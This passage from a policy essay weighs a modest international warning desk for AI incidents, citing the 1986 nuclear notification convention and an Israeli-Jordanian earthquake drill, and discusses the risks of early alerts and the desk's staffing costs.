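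Defenders of a modest role reply that sharing facts requires much less consent than making rules. A government that joins a warning system agrees to name a contact, use a common form and pass on certain facts, but it does not have to let anyone regulate its companies or inspect its data centres. The 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents required little more than this, and both superpowers signed it within months of Chernobyl. Some of the work needs no new agreement. The Financial Stability Board could add AI failures to its crisis procedures, and the UN digital office could publish a list of the contacts that countries sent it.

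Simon cites as a precedent a joint earthquake procedure that Israeli and Jordanian responders wrote and practised in a simulated disaster. He thinks AI companies, cloud providers and regulators need something similar, with a shared definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence and agreed terms for independent access to it. Earthquakes are an easier case because nobody is to blame and no trade secrets are involved. Still, the exercise suggests that officials can agree on who calls whom without resolving whether their governments trust each other.

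Even a narrow role would be controversial. A warning that certain payment agents are failing could start a run on the banks that use them, so A might object in good faith to an early alert. Someone would also have to decide which facts to pass on, and a body that left out the company's name to please A would soon lose B's trust. The terms of access that Simon proposes would be the hardest part to negotiate, because they come closest to inspection.

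Funding should be the smallest problem. Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people, so a desk with three people always on duty needs about 15. At $200,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The desk would be worth the expense only if companies called it, and at present an engineer in A who wanted to warn B would not know which number to call.
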